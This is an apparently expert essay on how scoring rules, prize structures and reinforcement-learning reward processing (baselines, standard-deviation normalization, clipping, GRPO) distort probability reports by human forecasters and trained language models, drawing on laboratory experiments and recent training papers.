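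Under this mechanism, as with payment in lottery tickets, anyone who prefers winning wants the highest chance of it, whatever their attitude to risk. Correlated events don't distort reports either, because the chance of winning is an average of separate scores, so forecasters can't use one report to hedge another.

The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants wins at most 2% of the time. If there are also 100 questions, a miss of 0.1 on one of them lowers the chance of winning by one in a million. Sempere and Lawsen, who also recommend lotteries, add that forecasters may still exaggerate if they want a high rank for their reputation.

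Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism for independent events. It holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. A forecaster who is behind gains nothing from extreme reports, because each lottery is only won or lost and a higher chance of winning is always better. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins the prize. The proof that forecasters will report honestly assumes that news about one event would not change their beliefs about the others, so it does not cover correlated events. If all the events are copies of one event, no mechanism can reliably find the best forecaster, however many copies there are.

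### A squared prize

Many contests divide the prize money instead of drawing a winner. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's total is the sum of their Peer scores, each of which is 100 times the difference between their logarithmic score and the average of the other forecasters' logarithmic scores. The forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that total, or zero if the total is negative. Metaculus uses this formula by default, although a competition's page can set different terms. For summer 2026, Metaculus announced a tournament for AI forecasting bots with a $50,000 pool and 300 to 500 questions.

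In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains why Metaculus makes prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score. Prizes proportional to the total itself would spread the money too thinly, and prizes proportional to its exponential would give everything to one person if there were enough questions. The exponential is also exponential utility with the sign of a reversed, so adding questions would not reduce exaggeration by a forecaster with a small share of the pool.

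When the pool is split in proportion to squared totals, a forecaster's incentive depends on their share. If their total is T and the other squared totals add up to B, their share is s = T²/(T² + B). Holding B fixed and differentiating twice gives an absolute risk aversion of (4s − 1)/T per point. The forecaster gains by exaggerating if they expect less than a quarter of the pool and by hedging if they expect more.

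In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain gives an example with 30 questions in which the leader has 1,200 points and 76% of the prize pool, and the runner-up has 600 points and 19%. If we treat each Peer score as a logarithmic score with a stake of 100, the leader would report about 0.77 for a belief of 0.8, and the runner-up would report about 0.81 for the same belief.

Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for enough independent questions, and usually changes a question's weight if it is highly correlated with others. The description is fair for strong forecasters. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, one of the top ten bots in the spring tournament averaged 13.2 points per question, which would be almost 4,000 points over 300 questions. A bot with that total and a small share of the pool would report 0.8 as about 0.806. But a forecaster who expects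 to do worse than average has a reason to exaggerate however long the tournament lasts, like the forecaster who is far behind a fixed target, because its expected total becomes more negative with every question.

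## Experiments with people on payment size and number of paid questions

Experimenters can measure the distortion by asking about events with known probabilities, such as rolls of dice, and comparing the reports with those probabilities. They can also vary the payments to test whether smaller stakes bring reports closer to beliefs. Smaller stakes do help, but people still distort their reports at payments of a few dollars, where ordinary curved utility over wealth would have almost no effect.

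### Caution over a few dollars

The small-stakes argument is often shortened to the claim that people are risk neutral over laboratory payments. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested that claim on 212 subjects, using choices between lotteries instead of probability reports. Each subject chose ten times between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. A risk-neutral person would take the safer lottery four times and then switch to the riskier one. One randomly drawn choice determined the payment.

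The subjects then faced the same ten choices with every prize multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. Some made these choices for real money, some hypothetically, and many did both.

| Prizes | Subjects choosing for real money | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 212 | about 5.2 | – |
| 20 times | 150 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 19 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
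| 90 times | 18 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

About two thirds of the subjects were risk averse even at ordinary prizes, which contradicts the claim of risk neutrality. But subjects became more cautious as the real prizes grew, which fits the small-stakes argument that risk matters less when payments are small. The larger prizes always came after the ordinary ones, which could have biased the comparison. However, the average went back to between 5.3 and 5.5 when the ordinary prizes returned at the end, so fatigue or practice probably doesn't explain the added caution.

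How much a smaller stake helps depends on the shape of the utility function, and the two usual shapes both fit badly. Constant absolute risk aversion with a = 0.2 per dollar explains the choices at ordinary prizes but predicts nine safe choices at 20 times those prizes, where the average was six. Constant relative risk aversion predicts no change at all. Holt and Laury therefore fitted a mixture of the two, in which relative risk aversion at a payment of x dollars is about

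0.269 + 0.0212 × x^0.731.

This is about 0.30 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. The second term approaches zero as payments shrink, but the first does not. If a forecaster applies this utility function to the payment for a quadratic score, a belief of 0.8 produces a report of 0.716 at a stake of $100 and 0.761 at $1. Cutting the stake by a factor of 100 therefore removes only about half of the distortion, and no stake brings the report above 0.763.

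That calculation extrapolates to payments smaller than most of those in the experiment. It also assumes that people judge each payment separately from their wealth. The experiment offers some support for this assumption: of the 46 subjects who won $77 in the middle of the session, 21 made the same number of safe choices afterwards as before, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. Constant absolute risk aversion would also explain why the winnings made so little difference, but it doesn't fit the subjects' choices when the prizes were larger.

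### Reports when the payment rises tenfold

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) varied the payments for the probability reports themselves. The experiment took place in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a research budget buys large incentives. The 301 subjects, all current or former university students, considered 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice. For each event, they picked one of 149 numbered pairs of payments calculated from the quadratic score. Each pair corresponded to a probability report, but the instructions did not mention probabilities or beliefs.

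In the control treatment, the highest possible payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $8.80. The experimenters drew one of the 30 events at random, rolled the dice and paid each subject for that event only. A second group faced payments ten times as large, up to slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third group saw the same large payments but knew these were hypothetical and that everyone would receive a flat 3,000 francs.

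Armantier and Treich prove that, for a risk-averse forecaster who applies utility to income, higher payments move reports towards 1/2 if relative risk aversion rises with income, have no effect if it is constant, and move reports closer to beliefs if it falls. In that last case, cutting the stake can make the distortion worse over some range, even if the distortion would eventually vanish at very small stakes. Their working hypothesis was constant relative risk aversion, the common assumption in experimental economics, under which the first two groups would give the same reports.

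They summarized the reports by fitting a curve that gives the typical report for each true probability. The table shows the curve's slope where the report equals the true probability. The slope would be 1 if people reported honestly and 0 if they gave the same report for every event. The table also shows the curve's value at a true probability of 0.8 for the simplest events. The last column shows the reports that exponential utility predicts with a scaled risk aversion of c ≈ 0.75 in the control treatment, the value that reproduces the control report.

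| Treatment | Subjects | Slope | Report for 0.8 | Prediction from exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical payments | 48 | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |
| Control | 43 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 (by construction) |
| Payments ten times larger | 43 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event occurs | 41 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event occurs | 44 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
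| Optional bet that pays double | 41 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Optional bet that pays fourfold | 41 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Raising the payments tenfold roughly tripled the distortion at a probability of 0.8, from 0.06 to 0.19. Exponential utility would need a c of about 4.4 to produce the report of 0.61, so scaled risk aversion rose about sixfold. It would have risen tenfold under constant absolute risk aversion and stayed the same under constant relative risk aversion, so the result is closer to constant absolute risk aversion. The result also counts against scale-free criteria as a full explanation, because a forecaster using one would give the same reports at both payment levels.

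Even the control group was more cautious than expected utility over wealth can plausibly explain. A c of 0.75 at a stake of $8.80 implies a risk aversion of about 0.086 per dollar. A person with that attitude to wealth would refuse any fifty-fifty bet that could lose them more than about $8 (roughly a tenth of a new graduate's monthly salary), however large the prize. Rabin's argument therefore applies here too, and utility of income is a more believable explanation.

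Risk attitude can't account for all of the distortion, though. The 30 events came in three sets of ten, with the same probabilities in each set. In the simplest set, the dice formed a number from 1 to 100 and the event was a range, such as 1 to 25. In the hardest, subjects had to work out the probability that the sum of two dice would fall in a given range. The people and payments were the same, but the harder arithmetic roughly doubled the distortion. In the control treatment, the slope was 0.74 for the simplest set and 0.49 for the hardest, and the fitted report for 0.8 fell from 0.74 to about 0.68.

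Expected utility does not predict this difference. Armantier and Treich suggest that subjects treated probabilities that were hard to calculate as if they were ambiguous, and became more cautious. Subjects who could not calculate an answer may also have reported probabilities closer to the middle. The explanations matter to a payer because a smaller stake can reduce caution but does not make the arithmetic easier.

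### What happened without incentives

Subjects with hypothetical payments gave reports that were closest to the true probabilities on average, but less consistent. Over the ten simplest events, these subjects ranked neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the control group and just under once in the group with large payments.

Armantier and Treich also count extreme reports, those below about 7% or above about 93%, as a sign of noise. This measure is harder to interpret because two of the ten simplest events had probabilities of 3% and 5%, so an honest subject would give two extreme reports. Subjects averaged 2.1 extreme reports under hypothetical payments and 1.1 in the control treatment. With large payments, the 43 subjects gave one extreme report in total, while honest subjects would have given 86.

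Armantier and Treich conclude that hypothetical payments may be preferable for someone willing to accept more noise in exchange for less bias. Of the other experiments they cite, Gächter and Renner's also found that financial incentives reduced noise, but Sonnemans and Offerman's found no difference between a quadratic score and a flat fee. Conditions in Ouagadougou also suited a flat fee, because the subjects had no reason to favour one answer and needed no research to form a belief. Without those conditions, a flat fee gives no protection against the other motives and lack of effort that are also a problem with very small stakes.

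Participants in the hypothetical treatment received a flat fee whatever they reported, so the treatment didn't test very small stakes. A real payment of, say, 400 francs would have tested the small-stakes argument better, but the smallest payment that depended on the reports was the control payment.

### Bonuses and bets on the same event

Two groups received an outside stake, a bonus paid if the event occurred, whatever they reported. The theory of outside stakes predicts that this bonus lowers reports. With a bonus of half the maximum score payment, reports should equal beliefs at a probability of 1/4. With a bonus of twice that payment, reports should be below beliefs at every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

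For likely events, reports fell, as the theory predicted, but the larger bonus had a weaker effect than expected. At a true probability of 0.8, the smaller bonus lowered the fitted report from 0.74 to 0.69, close to the predicted 0.68. Quadrupling the bonus lowered it only to 0.64, far above the predicted 0.48. The theory failed for unlikely events. At a true probability of 0.2, the larger bonus should have lowered the report to about 0.09, but the fitted curve gives 0.29, slightly above the control group's 0.27. Reports equalled true probabilities at about 0.43 with the smaller bonus and 0.39 with the larger one, whereas the theory predicted 1/4 for the smaller bonus and no such point for the larger.

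So outside stakes distort people's reports, but less than the odds formula implies, and mostly when the event is likely. This is possibly because subjects thought of the bonus and the score, at least in part, as separate payments. A payer should be cautious about relying on this in other settings. Armantier and Treich point out that outside the laboratory an expert's investments or career often depend on the event, and that these stakes are usually much larger than any payment for the forecast.

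The last two groups could create their own outside stake. They received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it that the event would occur. A winning bet returned two or four times the amount bet. In theory, a subject who bets some but not all of the money will report the probability at which the bet breaks even, 1/2 or 1/4, whatever the subject believes, because the subject adjusts the size of the bet to fit that belief instead of adjusting the report.

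The average reports became flatter but did not settle at these values. Subjects bet something even on unlikely events and did not bet everything on likely ones, which expected utility does not predict either. Still, the more they bet on an event, the more biased their report on it tended to be. They took a risk on the bet and used the score as partial insurance.

### Paying for one question or for all of them

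In *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues describe two payment schemes with the same maximum payment of €20. Subjects judged 120 statements, 100 about share prices and 20 about dice. In the ONE treatment, the experimenters drew a single statement at random and paid up to €20 for it. In the ALL treatment, they paid up to about 17 cents for every statement. Reporting a probability 0.1 away from their belief cost subjects an average of a sixth of a cent per statement in both treatments.

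Each report carries more risk under ONE than under ALL. For a forecaster with exponential utility and a = 0.05 per euro, c is 1 under ONE and about 0.008 under ALL, so with a belief of 0.8 the forecaster reports 0.720 under ONE and 0.799 under ALL. With square-root utility applied to total earnings, the reports are 0.737 and just under 0.8. A subject with the same belief who weights losses twice as heavily as gains and judges each statement separately, with a reference point that moves with the stake, reports 0.667 under both schemes.

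Offerman and Palley report that the 93 subjects in this experiment answered exactly 1/2 in 15.3% of cases where the probability was known, although 1/2 was correct in only 5%. Loss aversion, unlike smooth utility, would explain the excess. Rounding, or using 50% to mean "I don't know", could also explain it, and the frequency alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Paying for every question reduces the stake on each, but if the outcomes are related, subjects can use one report to hedge another. Offerman and colleagues prevented such hedging for the dice statements in ALL by having each subject shake a box with a separate pair of dice in each of its 20 compartments. In Ouagadougou, a single roll could settle any of the 30 events. If the experimenters had paid for all 30 from that roll, luck would not have averaged out across questions in the same way, and subjects could have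 hedged.

Paying for one question at random prevents that kind of hedging but keeps the full stake on every report. A subject with the control group's apparent risk aversion reports a probability of 0.8 as 0.74 under the random draw. If the same subject received a thirtieth of the payment for each of 30 independent events, exponential utility would predict a report of about 0.798.

Drawing one event at random also does not prevent hedging between two decisions that are paid together. The betting treatments paid subjects for both their bet and their report on the drawn event. Blanco and colleagues suggest paying for either the forecast or the other decision, chosen at random. Armantier and Treich describe this remedy but add that such methods remain mostly unproven in practice.

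For unrelated questions, paying for all of them seems better than paying for one drawn at random. If subjects think about their total earnings, good and bad luck average out. If they judge each question separately, each stake is still small, which helps if their relative risk aversion rises with income, as it appears to have done in both Ouagadougou and Holt and Laury's experiment. Paying for every question makes no difference for loss-averse subjects who judge each question separately. The choice is harder when questions are related, and the random draw is safer if the payer worries more about one report influencing another than about every report moving towards 1/2.

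Lottery tickets should in theory remove the need to choose, provided that bonuses and bets also pay in tickets, but the evidence is less encouraging. Armantier and Treich cite a 1999 paper by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink whose title says that money does not induce risk-neutral behaviour and that binary lotteries "do even worse". Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson later found that information about the incentives increased misreporting under such a scheme.

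### Did subjects think about the total?

The pooling argument assumes that people judge the combined payment, but comparing ONE with ALL cannot establish that they do. ONE and ALL differ in both the payment per question and the number of questions that count. Under exponential utility, a subject who judges each 17-cent payment separately gives exactly the same reports as one who judges the total, so accurate reports in ALL would be consistent with either approach.

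As part of the instructions before the paid questions, subjects in both treatments worked through an imaginary series of 100 similar statements and saw that the total score was highest when their report matched the percentage that were true. The instructions then explained that the real statements were not repeated and that there was no right or wrong answer. This lesson may have made both groups report more like people who maximize expected value, but it cannot by itself explain a difference between the treatments, since both groups received it.

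A better test would keep the payment per question at 17 cents and vary only the number of independent paid questions. With the utility function that Holt and Laury fitted, a subject paid for one question would report a belief of 0.8 as about 0.76. A subject paid for 120 questions would still report about 0.76 if they judged each payment separately, but almost exactly 0.8 if they judged the total payment.

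## Reward scaling, baselines and batch-wide normalization in training

Experimenters can only infer what a person's utility function applies to. A developer who trains a language model to state probabilities can find this in the training code, which specifies how each score becomes a reward and how each reward changes the model. Normalizing the rewards makes their size mostly irrelevant, but it doesn't make risk attitude irrelevant.

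### How a score changes the model

A policy-gradient method samples several responses to each question, called rollouts, which in this case end with a stated probability. The training code scores each report against the outcome and gives each rollout an advantage, usually its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely. If π(r) is the probability that the model gives report r, the adjustment is proportional to the average over rollouts of

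advantage × ∇log π(r),

where ∇log π(r) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises log π(r) fastest.

Suppose that a model cannot tell apart a set of events, 80% of which happen, and that two rollouts report 0.8 and 0.7. If the event happens, the reports score 0.96 and 0.91, so the first has an advantage of 0.025 over the average of the two. If it does not, they score 0.36 and 0.51, and the first has an advantage of −0.075. On average, the report of 0.8 has an advantage of 0.8 × 0.025 − 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.005. One question in five favors the report of 0.7, by three times as much as each of the others favors 0.8, but over many questions the honest report of 0.8 comes out ahead. The signal is noisy enough that it takes about 64 such questions for the average advantage to be as large as its standard error.

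On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected score, which weights each outcome's score by the outcome's frequency. No utility function transforms the scores first, so training that maximizes the expected reward is risk neutral. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is therefore p, the frequency of the event given the features of the question that the model can detect.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* with a minimal model that answered questions from 20 categories by choosing one of 99 probabilities. Each category had a known rate of positive answers, and the reward was the logarithmic score. They trained the model with three methods that subtract different baselines and do not divide by a standard deviation. With each method, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was at most 0.005. For a four-billion-parameter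 language model that predicted the results of gene experiments, the gap was at most 0.04.

Related questions do not distort reports either, because the objective is a plain expected sum. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast 1,028 events, most events at several dates before the outcome was known, which made 3,965 forecasts in all. Forecasts for the same event depend on the same outcome, which would give a risk-averse forecaster reason to hedge. With an expected sum, the best report for each forecast is the same as if it were the only one.

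### What the size of the reward affects

Multiplying every reward by k multiplies every update by k but does not change which report is best. A larger k has the same effect as a larger learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. It has almost no effect with an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

The scale of the reward matters when the objective includes something besides the score. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by relative entropy. Suppose the original model's reports for a question are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the event's true frequency is 0.8. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each report by a factor proportional to e^(−k(r − p)²/λ), where k is the reward's scale, r is the report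 and p is the true frequency. With λ = 0.01, the new reports center on 0.733 for k = 1, 0.790 for k = 10 and only 0.633 for k = 0.1. A developer who shrank the reward as a precaution against risk aversion would therefore pull the reports back towards those of the original model.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left this penalty out because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the original model. Ye and colleagues kept an extra reward term that only penalizes badly formatted responses. A model can avoid that penalty without changing its forecast, so the penalty's size does not affect which report is best.

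If another reward term favours high probabilities, the earlier formula r = p + m/(2k) applies. Dividing the combined reward by a constant scales m and k equally, so the report stays the same. Dividing only the score changes k but not m, which changes the report.

### Why a baseline is harmless

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward adds −b × ∇log π(r) to each update. Averaged over the model's own reports, this term is

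−b × Σ π(r) ∇log π(r) = −b × Σ ∇π(r) = −b × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all the reports add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction. It may depend on the question and even on the outcome, which the model does not see when it samples a report, but it must not depend on the report itself.

The mean reward of a question's group of rollouts breaks this condition slightly, since it includes the reward of the rollout being judged. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts, the average update is one eighth smaller but has the same direction. Using the mean reward of the other rollouts as the baseline removes this effect.

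Turtel and colleagues subtracted only the group mean when they trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with five proper scoring rules. The same report is best under all five rules, but properness does not determine how quickly training reaches it, and the models' calibration still differed after 200 steps. The calibration gap was 0.110 before training. It fell to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and 0.057 with the quadratic score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates its incentives near 1/2. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

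### Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch

Many training methods also divide rewards by a standard deviation. Dividing by a constant is the same as choosing a different k, so it leaves the best report unchanged. A standard deviation calculated from the rewards is not quite constant, because it depends on the outcomes.

In a batch of B questions with honest reports spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quadratic scores have a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.197. An added question with a belief of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not, and the second outcome gives the larger standard deviation. The variance is an average over the whole batch, so one outcome changes it by an amount proportional to 1/B.

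If the deviation is d₁ when the event occurs and d₀ when it does not, training behaves as if the odds of the event were multiplied by d₀/d₁. In a batch of 32 questions, d₁ is about 0.195 and d₀ is about 0.211, so the best report for a belief of 0.8 is about 0.81. The best report is still slightly overconfident in larger batches, at about 0.802 with 256 questions and 0.8004 with 1,024.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend batch-wide normalization in *REINFORCE++* because, they argue, the batch's mean and standard deviation approach constants as the batch grows. In their example, a batch of 1,024 rollouts might contain 256 distinct prompts with four rollouts each. For forecasts, the relevant batch size is 256, because the four rollouts for each prompt share a single outcome.

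Most of the practical evidence comes from mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gave better accuracy than dividing by the group's own standard deviation. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a Mistral reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalizing by minibatch, normalizing by group and not normalizing. Neither comparison measured whether stated probabilities matched how often the answers were correct.

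A deviation that is nearly constant within a batch can still change a great deal over a training run. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, Deka (2026) studied a recipe for training small models to answer biomedical questions with probabilities. The recipe combines an ordinary logarithmic score, which has a fixed weight, with a policy-gradient term based on proper scores. For the policy-gradient term, the code adds random noise to the model's outputs, rewards the noise that improves the score, and divides the rewards by their deviation across the minibatch.

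As training goes on, the recipe reduces the noise, so the differences between rewards shrink and dividing by their deviation magnifies them more. In Deka's measurements, the policy-gradient term pointed in almost the same direction with and without the division, but the recipe made it about 4 times too large early in training and 14 to 15 times too large at the end. The policy-gradient term's weight relative to the logarithmic term rose from about 5 to almost 20. Both terms favour honest reports, so the imbalance should not have changed which report was best, but it gave most of the weight to the noisier term. The recipe was 2.5 to 3.0 points less accurate than training on the logarithmic score alone. Dropping the division and using the other samples' mean as the baseline recovered most of the lost accuracy.

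### How risk attitude gets into training

Training that maximizes expected reward is risk neutral, so a risk attitude has to come from a nonlinear transformation of the reward or from a risk-sensitive objective.

*C²GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) trains reasoning models to have confidence that matches their rewards. In one set of logic puzzles the rewards are −3, −1, −0.5 and 3, so each is passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to give a target between 0 and 1. The method is not designed for proper scores, and applying the sigmoid to one would change the best report. A sigmoid gets steeper up to zero and flatter after it, so the direction of the change depends on where the scores lie. With the standard sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the score 1 − (r − y)², the best report for a belief of 0.8 is about 0.77. With the score −(r − y)², which Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues use,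 it is about 0.82, although the two scores differ only by a constant.

Clipping rewards is also a nonlinear transformation, and a potentially severe one. Hu and colleagues list it among their implementation techniques, after normalization. Suppose the code raises any score more than two standard deviations below the batch mean to exactly two below. In the batch above, the minimum score is then about 0.44. A report of certainty earns 1 if the event occurs and 0.44 if it does not, so its expected score at a belief of 0.8 is 0.888. An honest report earns 0.96 or 0.44, because clipping raises its lower score too, and its expected score is 0.856. With this minimum, the best report is 1 for every belief above 0.56.

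Turtel and colleagues instead clip the reported probability at 0.001 and 0.999, which does not distort reports of beliefs inside that range. Policy-gradient methods often clip the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities of producing a response, and Bereket and Leskovec found that this did not bias the reported probabilities.

The best-known recent risk-sensitive objective comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. For each prompt, they replace the average reward R of the model's responses with

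(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)).

As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A positive β is risk seeking and gives extra weight to the best responses. Jiang and colleagues use a positive β on mathematics problems to stop the model from settling on one way of solving them. They report that the model solves more problems within several attempts and is no less accurate on a single attempt.

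Rewards for mathematics problems are usually 0 or 1, and applying the exponential to two values cannot change which is better. Yu, Zuo and colleagues prove in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) that for such rewards the exponential only rescales each group's mean-centered advantages. At β = 1, the multiplier for a group with one correct answer in 16 is about 2.4 times that for a group with 15 correct. The exponential can change the ranking of probability reports because their scores take many values.

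The odds formula may not predict the result here, because Jiang and colleagues average over the responses to one prompt, and in forecasting these all share one outcome. If the model always gives the same report, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving the ordinary score. The risk adjustment therefore applies to variation among rollouts, not to uncertainty about the outcome. With a negative β, which would normally mean risk aversion, the best policy is still to report p every time. With a large positive β, the model gains by varying its reports. At β = 4 and p = 0.8, reporting 1 in 80% of rollouts and 0 in the rest gives an objective value of 0.879, compared with 0.84 for always reporting 0.8, even though no single report then reveals the probability.

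### The order of operations

If a developer applies exponential utility with a = 1 to each question's score, the reported probability depends on whether the code normalizes before or after applying the utility.

| Operations, in order | Scaled risk aversion c | Best report for p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the utility to the score | 1 | 0.720 |
| Multiply by 0.01, apply the utility, divide by the batch deviation | 0.01 | 0.799 |
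| Divide by a batch deviation of 0.2, apply the utility | 5 | 0.599 |
| Multiply by 0.01, divide by the batch deviation, apply the utility | 5 | 0.599 |

In the second row, the utility acts on payoffs between 0 and 0.01, where it is almost a straight line. The transformed rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.002, but dividing by that number restores the gradient to the size it would have with normalized raw scores. The developer therefore gets the accuracy of small stakes without the weak incentive that small payments give people. This works unless the rewards are so small that rounding errors matter.

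In the third row, dividing by 0.2 stretches the scores to five times their original range before they reach the utility. Making the original reward smaller does not reduce this stretched range, because multiplying the scores by 0.01 also multiplies their deviation by 0.01. The utility therefore receives exactly the same numbers in the fourth row as in the third.

When training code hard-codes a = 1, changing the unit changes the preferences, because a stays the same. This is the reverse of Liu and Saona's point about units of money.

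The order in which the code subtracts the baseline and applies the utility can also matter. Subtracting one constant from every reward has no effect under exponential utility. Subtracting the question's group mean before applying the utility does have an effect, because that mean depends on the outcome. Once the rollouts roughly agree, their centered scores are close to zero whether or not the event occurs, so the two marginal utilities are almost equal and training settles near 0.8. If the code subtracts the group mean after applying the utility, the mean is an ordinary baseline and the reports in the table do not change.

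### Averaging gradients is not pooling

Training code usually averages gradients over a minibatch of questions before each update. The code applies the utility to each score separately before this averaging, so it does not pool the scores. At c = 1, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is still 0.720, whether the minibatch contains 32 questions or 32,000. A larger minibatch makes the gradient estimate less noisy, so training converges to the distorted report more reliably.

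For real pooling, the code would have to combine the scores of a whole set of questions first and apply the utility once to the result. If T is the combined score of N reports, the gradient of the expected utility is the average of

U(T) × [∇log π(r₁) + … + ∇log π(r_N)].

Every response in the set gets the same weight, U(T), however good or bad it was individually, which makes it hard to assign credit. The total of 100 similar, independent scores has ten times the standard deviation of a single score, so detecting one report's effect from the total takes about a hundred times as many samples as detecting it from that report's own score.

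In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with an objective of this kind. They sample G answers to each of several questions and randomly assign them to G bundles, each with one answer per question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers. The objective gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores the highest-scoring ones. Every answer in a bundle gets the same advantage, so a correct answer in a poor bundle can get a worse advantage than a wrong answer in a good one. They pool answers for a different reason than a forecaster would. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, comparing those answers with each other provides no signal, but bundle scores still vary.

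A better baseline would solve much of the credit problem for forecasts. For each report, the code can subtract the utility that the set would have had if that question's score were replaced by a fixed number b. This baseline does not depend on the report, so it leaves the average update unchanged. When one score has little effect on the total, what remains is approximately

U'(T) × (own score − b).

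Each report now gets credit for its own score multiplied by the marginal utility of the total, T. If T is the average of many independent scores, the outcome of any one question barely changes that marginal utility, so the best report is close to the belief. If the questions' outcomes are correlated, the marginal utility varies with each outcome and the distortion returns. A developer who only wants honest probabilities can avoid the distortion by leaving out the utility function.

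## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can push reports to 0 or 1, whereas dividing by a single standard deviation computed over a large batch barely changes the best report.

Two rollouts are enough to show the problem. Suppose one reports 0.9 and the other 0.8 for events that happen 80% of the time, and the reward is the quadratic score.

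| | Event occurs (80%) | Event does not occur (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Score for reporting 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean-centered | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 0.9, also divided by the group's deviation | +0.71 | −0.71 | +0.42 |

The report of 0.9 scores slightly higher than the honest 0.8 four times out of five and much lower the fifth time, so training with mean-centering alone favours 0.8. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes all these differences the same size, and training then favours 0.9 because it scores higher more often.

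Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, in groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. As in a contest for a single prize, the margin of victory doesn't matter. The higher report scores better whenever the event occurs, so if the event is more likely than not, training favours the higher report in every pair, even if the pair is 0.98 and 0.99.

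### The tilted target

In larger groups the margins matter somewhat, but the problem remains because all the rollouts for a forecasting question share one outcome. Their scores may vary a little if the event occurs and a lot if it does not, so the divisor depends on the outcome.

Ye and colleagues prove what this does to the training signal. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if k occurs. Let ε be the small constant that the code adds to the deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In a large group, the average update is the one that a proper score would produce if each outcome k had a probability proportional to

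**q(k)/(σ_k + ε).**

The proof handles each outcome separately. If outcome k occurs, the mean and standard deviation of a large group's scores approach fixed values, so the update is the ordinary gradient for that outcome divided by σ_k + ε. Averaging over outcomes multiplies each of these gradients by q(k). The result is an ordinary proper-score update in which outcome k has weight q(k)/(σ_k + ε) instead of q(k). Under a proper score, the best report matches the weights on the outcomes, rescaled to add up to 1. Here that report is the tilted target. It equals the true probabilities only if the scores have the same standard deviation under every outcome.

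For a yes/no question, suppose the reports cluster near r with a small standard deviation s. A small change in a report changes its score by the slope of the scoring rule, so σ₁ ≈ S₁'(r) × s if the event occurs and σ₀ ≈ −S₀'(r) × s if it does not. For any smooth proper rule, the ratio S₁'(r)/[−S₀'(r)] is (1 − r)/r, as the derivation of the odds formula showed. If ε is negligible,

**target odds = p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁ = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r).**

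The target's odds are the odds of the true probability times the odds of the current report. At p = r = 0.8, they are 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 0.94. So training changes the reports of even a model that reports honestly. If its reports rose to 0.94, the target would rise to 0.985, and if they then rose to 0.985, the target would rise to 0.996.

Whatever the current report is, the target is above it when p is above 1/2 and below it when p is below 1/2. This pushes reports towards 0 or 1 on every question except an exact toss-up, though more weakly when p is near 1/2. If reports started out honest and jumped to the target each time, they would pass 0.99 after three jumps for an event with probability 0.8 and after 22 for one with probability 0.55.

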